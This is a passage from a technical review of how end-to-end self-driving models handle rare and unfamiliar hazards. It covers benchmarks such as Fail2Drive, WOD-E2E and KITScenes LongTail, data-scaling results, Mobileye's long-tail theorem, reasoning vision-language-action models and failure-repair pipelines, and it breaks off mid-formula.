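*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a harsher test. It uses CARLA, a driving simulator in which researchers often train and test models on the same kinds of scenario, and adds 17 new kinds, including unfamiliar obstacles, animals crossing the road and people walking along the lane. Each of the 100 changed routes is paired with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic, so any difference in performance comes from the change. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that the model drives the simulated car and its actions affect what happens next.

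The table gives the share of routes that each of the seven trained models completed successfully.

| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |

On average, the models lost 22.8% of their success rate. They still completed most of the routes they could handle before the change, which they could not have done if they needed every situation given to them in advance. The loss varied widely between kinds of change.

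Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate and a driving score for the four best models. This combined score fell by 7.2% when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by about 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by about 54% when it had to do something rare in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

When the team blocked the road with a wall, usually one with a picture of a road printed on it, all four models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it has lidar, which detects a wall regardless of what is printed on it. It also hit other large obstacles that showed up plainly in its lidar data. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it needs no cameras and cannot overlook anything. It handled a construction site perfectly,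 but failed every time when the team removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign.

PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than to stay out of occupied space. The general rule against driving into occupied cells would apply to the wall, the obstacles and the construction site without any training on them. A car with both the rule and a trained model should therefore do better in these cases than one with the model alone, as long as the rule can override the model.

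Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to real roads. CARLA contains a small set of objects that recur in the same arrangements, which a model can easily memorise. A company's fleet encounters far more variety, but a company that tests its models only on familiar types of scenario would not discover such memorisation.

### Wagons, animals and people on the ground

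*Fail2Drive* tests cases similar to several of the argument's own examples. The team replaced pedestrians with animals to see whether the models would still give way. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with a roughly human build, such as deer and zebras, than to compact ones, such as pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD was more likely to label an animal a pedestrian when its legs were clearly visible, and it drew the bounding box around the legs.

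Dogs and cats are low and compact, so they may be among the harder animals for these models. None of the scenes tested whether a model predicts a dog after detecting a cat.

An older person who has fallen poses a similar problem because of their shape. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye discuss a motorcycle rider lying in the road. Training minimises the average error over all examples, so if only one in a million shows a fallen rider, failing on all of them barely raises the average, and training does little to correct the fault. To illustrate a fault their software might diagnose, they describe a detector that seems to need a head, a torso and legs, and that scores people too low when some of these are out of sight. They give no failure rate, but the fault resembles HiP-AD's reliance on legs.

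The four best models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 on the test with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, which is the closest test to a lone wagon. A wagon pulled by a child should be easier, because the child is a familiar cue to slow down.

Slowing down may not be enough if the child walks along the lane. In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane, and the car had to follow at a safe distance or overtake safely. Models often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo, which can also describe the scene in words, collided in 87% of these runs and often described a car or cyclist that was not there. It had learned to follow vehicles, but this did not carry over to people on foot.

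Waymo's collection of rare scenes includes cyclists losing control near the car, the closest match to the child wobbling on a bicycle. It also includes animals, as well as furniture and other debris, in the road.

### Waymo's rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments at the stated length of 20 seconds would come to about 22. Waymo released the dataset because older ones contain mostly uneventful driving. On one of them, nuScenes, a program can score well by extending the car's recent motion, without using the cameras.

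Waymo says that situations like these make up less than 0.03% of driving. An automatic search of 6.4 million miles of its driving logs marked 6,888 miles as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in 3,100 of the total. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. The figure depends on the search rules, so it excludes any hazard that nobody thought to search for and that the software did not flag.

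For each scene in the test, trained raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking points off for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. Software compares the model's path with the rated ones at the three- and five-second marks. If the model's path is close enough to a rated path, it receives that path's score. Beyond that margin, the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

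Under these rules, a model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and did something completely wrong in the rest would average 8. At higher speeds, the margin is 4 metres along the road after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five, so a path that stops 3 metres too far forward can receive full marks even if a child was standing there. The test is also open-loop, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

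Scores have risen slowly. Among the 2025 entries, Swin-Trajectory scored 7.543 and Poutine 7.986. In 2026, the larger version of *DriveMA* scored 8.079, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135. These last two models state reasons or intended actions in words. *NativeDrive* (2026) scored 7.86, the best in its comparison among models trained without reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

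The models do worse on the hardest scenes. The smaller version of *DriveMA* averaged 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo hand-picked as especially challenging.

Seo and Joa provide the most interesting evidence of generalisation, because they did not retrain the driving network for Waymo's cars. It had been trained on a different vehicle with different cameras, so they used fixed rules to convert Waymo's images and the network's paths. On 358 scenes from Waymo's validation set, the unchanged network scored 8.236. A small controller, which they tuned on other Waymo scenes, raised the score to 8.303. The network's skill in rare situations evidently did not depend on training on Waymo's recordings.

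However, most entrants trained on Waymo's rare scenes. The training and test sets contain the same broad categories, such as construction zones, debris and cyclists, though the test set includes some cities that are not in the training set. A good score shows that a model can handle rare situations, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds of hazard that were missing from its training.

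### Detecting the danger and still crashing

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran two published models through NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images in which another vehicle is stopped in the car's path or approaches it head-on or from the side. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of the tests and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. These collisions are a different problem from the one in the original argument, which locates the danger in hazards that the machine cannot represent.

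DiffusionDrive had a class for vehicles and had reliably detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, but it still planned a bad path. It hit a stationary vehicle in about 7% of runs, an oncoming one in 57% and one approaching from the side in 50%. Human drivers would probably fail to avoid some of these collisions too. Even so, the pattern suggests that the model had learned how to respond to a stopped car but not to a car in the wrong lane.

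PlanT 2.0 had the same problem in *Fail2Drive*, where it failed even though it was given every object's position. Adding object classes would not help in either case, because the models lacked training in how to respond. Seyam and colleagues roughly halved both collision rates by retraining each model on 50 generated scenes.

They also cite a result from Challenger, a benchmark that generates video of sudden lane changes, cut-ins and vehicles emerging from blind spots. Collision rates there were up to 26 times as high as on ordinary nuScenes recordings. That ratio may exaggerate the problem because the ordinary rates are tiny. *RoCA* (2025) lists rates between 0.13% and 0.45% for a range of models on nuScenes, and 26 times 0.13% is about 3.4%. Challenger is also open-loop, meaning the model's plans don't steer the car, and its generated vehicles are designed to pass close to the car. NeuroNCAP's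 28.0% is more worrying because SparseDrive was steering in that test.

### Driving in a new city

A city can be unfamiliar to a driving model even if it contains no strange objects. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which the driving model SparseDrive was trained only on recordings from Boston, then tested in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road.

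| Test area | Average distance from the human driver's path | Planned paths that would collide |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The distance roughly doubled. The collision rate rose between 10 and 51 times, but Boston's rate is so low that a few scenes more or less would change the ratio greatly. Letting the model adapt while running reduced the errors in all three districts, but they stayed well above Boston's. SparseDrive is a research model trained on little data by industry standards, and a model trained on dozens of cities would probably transfer better.

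*CityGen* (2026) likewise finds that performance often drops severely in new cities, and attributes this to differences in appearance, road layout and traffic patterns. Some differences are local customs, such as the "Pittsburgh left" that Koopman mentions, in which a driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green. A car trained elsewhere would have no basis for predicting this.

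Driving models can sometimes adapt to a new city without recordings of local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested driving models moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. Models that adapted by training on a reward, without examples from local drivers, did substantially better than models that did not adapt. The models still had to learn something specific to each city.

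### How much more data it takes

If models fail on unfamiliar cases, a company can collect more driving data and hope that the failures disappear. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million examples and found that the average distance from the human driver's path followed a power law:

error ∝ N^(−0.188),

where N is the number of training examples. Doubling the data reduces the error by about 12%. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data, and the 400-fold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest cuts it to about a third.

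That law covers only the open-loop test. When the models drove in 100 simulated scenes, safety improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues caution that the two kinds of test were not fully comparable. A later study by Baniodeh and colleagues found a closer match between open-loop and closed-loop results, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the slowdown may be partly due to Zheng and colleagues' setup.

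The choice of data also matters. In a training set of 2 million examples, Zheng and colleagues increased the examples of one difficult kind of highway entry from 643 to 1,485, while keeping the total the same. The error on that manoeuvre fell by 16.9%. If the manoeuvre followed the general law, getting the same improvement from ordinary data would take about 2.7 times the whole dataset, or more than 3 million extra examples instead of 842 well-chosen ones. This is a strong reason to search for rare cases, but the company first has to know which manoeuvre is causing trouble. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes rare events as too sparse for ordinary imitation and too diverse for a fixed set of test scenarios.

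### Mobileye's theorem

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that learning rare cases by collecting more data is even slower than this. They analyse a simple network that learns from one very common kind of example and a great many rare ones.

When a common situation has two equally good answers, such as an obstacle that drivers can pass on either side, each recording shows only one of them, chosen at random. Even after the network has learned that both are acceptable, each new recording pushes it slightly towards the one it shows. These random pushes disturb what the network is learning about rare cases.

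Suppose a rare case has probability p and the network trains on T examples. The case appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the network in the right direction. The accumulated noise grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The network learns the case once the useful pushes exceed the noise, which happens when

T ≈ 1 / (d p²).

A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much data.

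The next step is to add up all the rare cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank them from most to least common and assume that the case at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. The closer b is to 1, the heavier the tail. If ε is the total probability of the cases that the network has not yet learned, then

ε ∝ T^(−(b − 1)/(2b)).

| b | Exponent | Data needed to halve ε |
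|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 64 times as much |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | About 1,000 times as much |

With b at 1.25, reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% would take 10²⁰ times as much data, which no company could ever collect.

The exponent governs the chance of meeting a rare case that the network has not learned. This chance does not directly describe crashes, because a car may respond safely to such a case. It is also a different quantity from the average distance that Zheng and colleagues measured, so their exponent of 0.188 neither confirms nor refutes the theorem. The result depends heavily on b, and nobody knows the right value of b for road hazards.

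A more serious objection is that the theorem's assumptions rule out generalisation between rare cases. The correct answer for each case may be chosen at random, independently of the others, so learning about a shopping trolley would not help a network respond to a wagon. But real hazards have related answers, since slowing down is right for both. The theorem describes how slowly a network learns unrelated facts. The experiment with withheld scenario types suggests that driving models can learn some things that apply to cases outside their training.

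Noise also affects how much data is needed. If a network could learn a rare case after seeing it a fixed number of times, the data required would grow as 1/p instead of 1/p², and the exponent would double. At b = 1.25, halving ε would then take 32 times as much data instead of about 1,000. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical paper on long-tailed data, attributes the difficulty mainly to having too few examples of rare cases, not to noise in the answers. *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data* (Kang et al., 2024) studies data built from reusable rules, some much rarer than others, and obtains a different exponent, a/(1 + a), where a describes how quickly the rules become rare. In all three accounts, rare cases slow learning, but the accounts differ on why or by how much.

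Mobileye has a commercial interest in the pessimistic version. The article on the theorem ends by directing readers to Meteor, a Mobileye tool that finds types of scenario on which a model fails and gathers more examples of them. This interest does not make the mathematics wrong. The data on highway entries supports concentrating on known weaknesses, but the theorem is not evidence that Meteor finds the right ones.

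Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also call the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Even with such a list of hazards, the model still has to generalise within each entry, because the entries are broad, such as pedestrians spilling out of a bus.

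## Driving models that reason in words or recall similar cases

Recordings of human driving don't include the drivers' reasons, but a model can learn about reasons from text. Engineers build a vision-language-action model on a network trained on images and text, so it can state a reason as well as output a path. Other driving models look up similar past cases. Both designs come closer than ordinary driving models to reasoning from similar cases, which some people argue machines cannot do.

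### From images to a reason and a path

Nvidia describes a vision-language-action model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model extends Cosmos-Reason, a network that Nvidia had trained to answer questions about images and video. If a wagon rolls out between parked cars, Alpamayo-R1 would handle the scene in four steps:

1. It takes in two seconds of images from two forward cameras, along with the car's own recent motion.
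2. It divides each image into about 160 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
3. It writes a short explanation, one word or part of a word at a time, such as "slow down because a wagon has rolled into the lane".
4. It generates a path from the images, the motion and the explanation.

The fourth step starts with random numbers for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, one pair for each tenth of a second over about six seconds. The network corrects them repeatedly:

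a_new = a_old + δ · v(a_old, images, motion, explanation)

Here a is the whole list of numbers, v is the correction the network has learned to make, and δ is the step size, normally 0.1. After ten steps, the random numbers have become a plan. Software then works out the car's positions from the accelerations, which keeps the path smooth enough for a real car to follow. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second slows to 9.8 metres per second and covers 0.99 metres.

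To teach the model to explain its driving, Nvidia assembled 700,000 video segments with reasons written by people or by large models such as GPT-5. Each reason contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15, but a labeller can name anything that influenced the driver as the cause. Nvidia therefore didn't have to list hazards such as wagons in advance. This fits the earlier point that a car needs far fewer responses than there are hazards.

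However, none of the seven speed decisions is quite "slow down in case somebody appears", which is the decision needed for the wagon. The seven include yielding to a particular road user, following the vehicle ahead and slowing for a bend or a bump. Nvidia also told labellers to cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the reasons would not rely on hindsight. A labeller could therefore cite the wagon, but not a child who ran out three seconds later.

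### Where "a child may follow the wagon" could come from

A model could learn that a child may follow a wagon into the road even if no wagon appears in its driving data. Stories and accident reports describe children running after toys, so a network trained to predict the next word in such text will, if it predicts well, rate "a child" as a likely continuation of "a toy rolled into the road, followed by". Training on images with text connects the appearance of a wagon to the word and to what people write about wagons. Training on driving examples that include reasons connects sentences about children to slowing down. Together, these connections could lead the model to slow down when a wagon rolls into the road.

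One weakness of these models is turning words into positions. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with questions about real driving scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, answered 72.9% of the multiple-choice questions about motion correctly. But it gave an object's coordinates accurately only 2.4% of the time, and none of the paths it predicted for road users had an average error of 1 metre or less. After training on driving questions, three smaller models gave accurate coordinates about half the time, but still predicted almost no paths that accurately.

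A model may therefore learn from general training that children follow wagons, but not where this wagon will be in two seconds. Alpamayo-R1 addresses this by training a separate part of the network to produce the car's path.

### What the reasons added in Nvidia's tests

To test whether the reasons helped, Nvidia trained two models from the same starting point on the same video segments, one with written reasons and one without. Each model produced six candidate paths per scene, and Nvidia measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path. The reasons reduced this distance from 0.83 to 0.79 metres in ordinary scenes and from 0.99 to 0.87 metres in difficult ones. The gain was larger in difficult scenes, as one would expect if reasoning helps with unfamiliar situations. But a real car has to choose one path, and it may not choose the one closest to the human driver's.

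The model controlled the car in 75 simulated scenes, and the share where it left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so this difference could easily be chance. The other road users replayed recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

Both models had the same general training, so the comparison measures only the effect of the written reasons. Testing the idea about the wagon would require removing every wagon from the driving data and checking whether the car slows for one. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports that a test car drove through complex city traffic without human intervention, but a successful drive is weak evidence about rare hazards.

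### Looking up similar cases

A driving model can also consult a memory of past cases on the road. Engineers use a trained network to turn each past scene into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and store the vector with a lesson such as "slow down, a child followed the ball". When the car meets a new scene, the software turns it into a vector too and finds the nearest stored one. The driving model then receives the lesson stored with that vector, along with the camera images.

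A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without simple meanings, but an invented example with three numbers shows what can go wrong.

| Scene | Animal | Toy | Sudden movement into the road | Similarity to the new scene |
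|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: a cat bolts into the road | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | – |
| Stored: a cat sits by the kerb | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Stored: a ball rolls out and a child follows | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The software retrieves the case of the sitting cat, where the lesson is to drive on. The case of the ball would have been more useful, but it looks too different for the software to retrieve it, and people often make the same mistake.

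*MTRDrive* (2025) describes a system that retrieves past scenes by overall similarity. It encodes the front-camera view with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and finds scenes with a similar meaning. CLIP is much faster than a large generative model, which matters when the memory is large and the car is moving. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) criticises this kind of retrieval for overlooking the road layout and the positions of road users. A retrieved case can then resemble the present one in meaning but differ in the details that determine the safe response.

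*VLADriver-RAG* (2026) comes closer to analogy. Its software turns camera images into a graph of how the parts of a scene relate in space and time. It then retrieves past cases with a similar structure, much as in structure mapping, and passes them to a language model, which helps plan the path.

Even so, whether the software would recall the ball case when it sees the cat depends on which relations the graph contains. If the graph records only lanes, distances and speeds, it represents a dog chasing a cat as two animals moving in the same direction. The dog may also still be hidden when the cat runs out, in which case the graph cannot yet contain a chase. The software would then have to match the cat to the first moment of the ball case, when only the ball was visible, and use what happened next in that case to predict what will happen now. A good test would store the ball case but no chases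 between animals, and measure whether the car slows for the cat.

### A thousand unusual scenes in Germany

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason with ones that do not. They built a dataset, KITScenes LongTail, from two years of driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenes, including 400 for testing. Most of the 1,000 involve something uncommon, such as construction, bad weather, darkness, a road closure, an accident or overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour.

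Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and planned the next five seconds. Software compared the plan with several reference paths, each with its own score:

| Reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| Drives like the expert | 10 |
| Follows the instruction, but 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| Reasonable, but ignores the instruction | 4 |
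| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 |

Each plan's score is the score of the nearest reference multiplied by how similar the two are. For example, a plan that is 75% similar to the path with the wrong speed, which scores 7, gets 5.25. Jerky or winding plans lose up to 2 points. A plan that matches none of the references gets 3.5 before any such deduction. The test is open-loop, but in a separate check its scores correlated fairly well (0.59) with results from a closed-loop simulator.

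| Model | States reasons? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The results for the two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's successors to Alpamayo-R1, support this, as do OneVL's to a lesser extent. AutoVLA's do not, since it scored below both UniAD and DMAD, the standard end-to-end models. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. Nvidia had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries for Alpamayo-R1, while nuScenes, the dataset on which researchers developed UniAD, contains about six hours. Alpamayo might therefore have led this table even if it did not reason in words.

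None of the models did well. The median score was 3.5 for five of the seven and 2.5 for Epona and AutoVLA, so a typical plan scored no higher than one that matched no reference. Wagner and colleagues take mean scores around 4 to mean that typical plans are safe but ignore the instruction. That seems generous, because they also note that an unmatched plan may break traffic rules.

General-purpose models provide better evidence that knowledge from text and images can help with driving. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash had no driving-specific training and received only one front image, yet they scored 4.05 and 4.18, higher than UniAD, DMAD and OneVL. These results are hard to explain if a model needs a driving example of every situation. But the scenes test road closures and overtaking more than sudden hazards, and the reference crashes involve other vehicles and fixed objects, not people or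 animals.

### Paths that do not follow the stated reasons

A model may write that it will slow down for a wagon and then plan a path at constant speed. To measure how often this happens, Wagner and colleagues divided each plan into its first three seconds and its last two. They used simple rules to identify the steering and the change of speed in each part, giving four actions per plan. Software then turned the model's explanation into vectors and matched them to the nearest standard actions, so that "brake gently" and "slow down a little" would count as the same action. This matching was almost perfect in a test with reworded English phrases.

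All four stated actions matched the path in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. Requiring all four to match makes the results look worse than counting actions individually. For OneVL, 77% of individual actions matched, but all four matched in 39% of scenes, close to the roughly 35% expected if the actions were independent (0.77⁴). Even counted individually, though, only 56% of Alpamayo 2's actions matched.

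The measure may also be unfair to Alpamayo. The reasons that Nvidia wrote for Alpamayo-R1 contain at most two decisions. If the later versions give equally short reasons, the software has to find four actions in a text that describes at most two. Nvidia's own measure gave a much higher figure for Alpamayo-R1, but Nvidia had trained the model to do well on that measure. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for writing better reasons, the average grade for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between the reasons and the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When Nvidia rewarded agreement as well, agreement rose to 0.85.

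When the actions a driving model states and the path it plans disagree, either could be the better plan. Wagner and colleagues tested this by having a simple model of a car's motion carry out the stated actions. They also tested what happened when the part of the network that plans the path received no reasoning.

| Model | Scenes where all four actions match | Score of the model's own path | Score of the stated actions | Score without reasoning |
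|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |

The words were better than the path for AutoVLA, OneVL and all six general-purpose and robotics models in the study. The path was better for both versions of Alpamayo, which drove best in the study. The comparison somewhat favours the words, because the team had tuned the simple motion model on other scenes from the same dataset.

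Removing the reasoning changed the scores very little, and three of the four models did slightly better without it. Forcing both Alpamayo models to write nonsense made their paths only moderately worse. The network that plans the path can use the camera images directly, so it can work largely without the text. Alpamayo's lead over the other models therefore probably doesn't come from the reasons it writes while driving.

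This limits what anyone can learn from a car's explanations. If Alpamayo generates the sentence "a child may follow the wagon" and the car slows down, the sentence may have had little effect on the slowing. A model could also slow the car for the wagon without generating any text about a child.

### Learning from reasons without writing them

Reasons can still be useful during training. Huang and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving company Motional, collected 20,000 20-second clips of difficult driving in US cities including Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. The labels describe where things are, why the driver acted, and what might have happened if the driver had acted differently.

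The team trained several versions of one driving model on the same clips, changing only which labels it received. They scored each planned path from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2M + 0.5H),

where C measures avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault, D staying on the drivable area, P progress along the route, M comfort and H similarity to the human driver's path. Because C and D multiply everything else, a path that is comfortable but causes a crash scores badly.

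| Training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Paths only | 64.98 |
| Paths and reasons for decisions | 70.91 |
| Paths, reasons for decisions and alternatives | 72.04 |
| Paths and all three kinds of label | 73.09 |

None of these versions generated text while driving. The reasons helped because the network had to predict them during training. To predict "slow down because of the wagon", the network must keep information about the wagon that it might otherwise discard, and the path planner can use it too.

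This is stronger evidence that reasons help than the comparison between Alpamayo and UniAD, because the model's design and the clips stayed the same. But the labels are also a form of enumeration, since each one identifies what mattered in a particular scene. The training and test clips also come from the same collection, so the gain doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of hazard missing from all 20,000 clips.

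The same driving model transferred poorly from a different dataset, scoring only 52.63 after training on NAVSIM, which is older and more ordinary. Alpamayo 1.5, which had no training on these clips, scored 50.45, while UniAD, which was trained on them, scored 55.65. Alpamayo lost most of its points for driving unlike the human driver. It avoided collisions slightly better than UniAD, so its lower total doesn't mean it was more dangerous.

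### A written description of each hazard

*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner a description of the hazards as a separate input. A vision-language model running on remote servers examines images from eight cameras and fills in five fields: a scene description, a risk level, an intended manoeuvre, a short plan and a reason for it. Another network turns this text into vectors, and a smaller driving model combines them with the camera images and the car's recent motion.

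HERMES returns to explicit representation, but differently from the original argument. The planner receives an entry for the wagon that a model writes when the wagon appears, so nobody has to think of wagons beforehand. People checked the descriptions used for training and validation, but could not check those for the final test because Waymo keeps the test scenes private.

The descriptions helped on the validation scenes from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. Removing them and the parts of the network that process them lowered the score from 6.81 to 6.21, a drop of about a tenth of the possible range. Removing the car's recent motion lowered it more, to 5.51. Since people had checked the validation descriptions, unchecked ones might help less.

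On Waymo's test set, HERMES scored 7.39, higher than the four models Tang and colleagues chose for comparison, though several models covered earlier scored about 8. It beat all four in ten of the eleven types of scene, including debris on the road. The exception was scenes with cyclists, which is discouraging for cases like the child on a bicycle.

### Delay and invented objects

Writing out reasons delays a model's planning while the car is moving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path on a powerful graphics card, or 29 without the explanation. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of their model to write its reasons before planning. This version took 1,712 milliseconds, compared with 202 for the one that wrote nothing, and scored slightly lower (70.23 instead of 70.91).

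| Model | Time to plan | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, no explanation | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, short explanation | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| nuReasoning model, no explanation | 202 ms | 2.8 m |
| nuReasoning model, with explanation | 1,712 ms | 23.8 m |

A delay of 99 milliseconds is acceptable for most hazards. But a car that travels 24 metres before responding to a wagon between parked cars has probably already hit it. HERMES could be even slower, because the car would have to send its images to a remote server and wait for an answer. Tang and colleagues prepared all the descriptions in advance, so their scores do not reflect this delay.

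Models also describe things that are not there, as SimLingo did in *Fail2Drive*. Nvidia warns that a model trained to imitate written reasons may invent causes, because it learns to produce likely sentences and its training does not require them to match the images. Alpamayo-R1's grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 after further training, which suggests that the training reduced such errors. However, the grader was a language model, and the grade covers every kind of mistake, not only invented objects.

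Human checks give a better idea of how often strong models misjudge a driving scene. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft their reasons and had experts review the drafts. The experts agreed with 84.7% of the drafts about the driver's decision and 76.1% of those about alternative actions. Gemini also received the path the driver went on to take, an advantage no moving car has.

If a model's written explanation mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, a car that acts on it may brake hard with a truck close behind. Such an error does little harm in the Alpamayo models, because their explanations have little effect on how the car drives. Tang and colleagues limit the harm by giving the written plan a weight of only 0.3 when they add it to what the network computes from the cameras and the car's motion. The low weight also weakens a correct warning about a child behind a wagon.

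## Adding missing hazards after a failure

The argument requires people to supply every hazard in advance. In practice, companies add many hazards after a car has handled one badly. This means they don't need a complete list at the start, but they depend on the early failures being mild and on the repairs working.

### The repair loop

Suppose a car passes much too close to a wagon that has rolled into its lane. Engineers would typically repair the fault in six steps:

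1. Find the failure in driving logs, complaints, police citations or simulator runs.
2. Describe what went wrong.
3. Collect recordings of similar cases, or generate them.
4. Retrain the model on those cases, or change a rule.
5. Test whether the fault has gone and whether new ones have appeared.
6. Release the new software to the fleet and watch for the next failure.

The examples engineers collect after a failure depend on how they describe the hazard. If they call it a "wagon", they will collect pictures of wagons, but if they call it a "low object that blends into the road", they will also collect pictures of fallen branches, lost exhaust pipes and perhaps a person lying down, and one repair may cover all of them. The description can also be wrong. If the car detected the wagon but planned a bad path around it, thousands more wagon pictures would not help.

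Training that improves one of a network's behaviours can damage another, because the same numbers inside the network produce many different behaviours. Engineers therefore have to test for new faults, and they usually mix the new cases with ordinary driving to limit the damage. A hand-written rule carries a similar risk, since it may conflict with an existing rule.

### Thousands of scenes from one failure

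Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools that automate much of this loop. One, Meteor, searches millions of hours of recorded driving for failures that recur. In the company's example, a model had missed some hazards on the road, and Meteor generated the hypothesis that the model gave too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road, appear far away or have unusual shapes. Meteor then searches for other scenes that fit the hypothesis. If the model fails on those too, they become training examples. A scene with a wagon could fit the hypothesis even if nobody at Mobileye had thought of wagons.

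The second tool, Genario, turns the failure into synthetic video and can vary the obstacle's shape, size and position, as well as the road, light and weather. There are far too many combinations to list by hand, but the company can use them to generate many scenes from one failure. For example, 20 shapes, 10 positions, 4 kinds of light and 5 kinds of weather give 4,000 scenes.

All 4,000 show an obstacle lying in the road, though, and none shows a cat with a dog behind it. Mobileye accepts a limit of this sort. It says Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur and that nobody can realistically train against. This is hard to reconcile with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's claim that the right tools make the long tail enumerable. Both could be true if black swans, even added together, posed too little danger to matter,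 but in Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, such events made up nearly all the danger.

Mobileye was announcing its own products and gave no failure rates from before and after a repair.

### Scenes designed to make one model crash

Seyam and colleagues did measure the effect, and found that 50 generated scenes for each of two driving models roughly halved their collision rates. They also used a program to search for types of danger rather than choosing the types themselves.

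The program began with an ordinary recorded scene and adjusted how one other vehicle accelerated and steered until that vehicle was likely to hit the self-driving car. It had to calculate how the driving model would react to each adjustment. Because the model reacts to camera images, this required video of the adjusted scene, and generating one scene from six cameras took about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. A single search would have needed about 60 such videos.

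The team got around this by leaving out the cameras. They copied the part of the model that plans the path and placed a small network, called an adapter, in front of it. The adapter takes the positions and movements of everything in the scene, along with the lanes:

path = planner(adapter(scene))

For the copy to behave like the original, the adapter has to give the planner roughly what the cameras would have given it. The team trained the adapter to minimise

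w₁ · |adapter(scene) − camera features|² + w₂ · |copy's path − original path|²,

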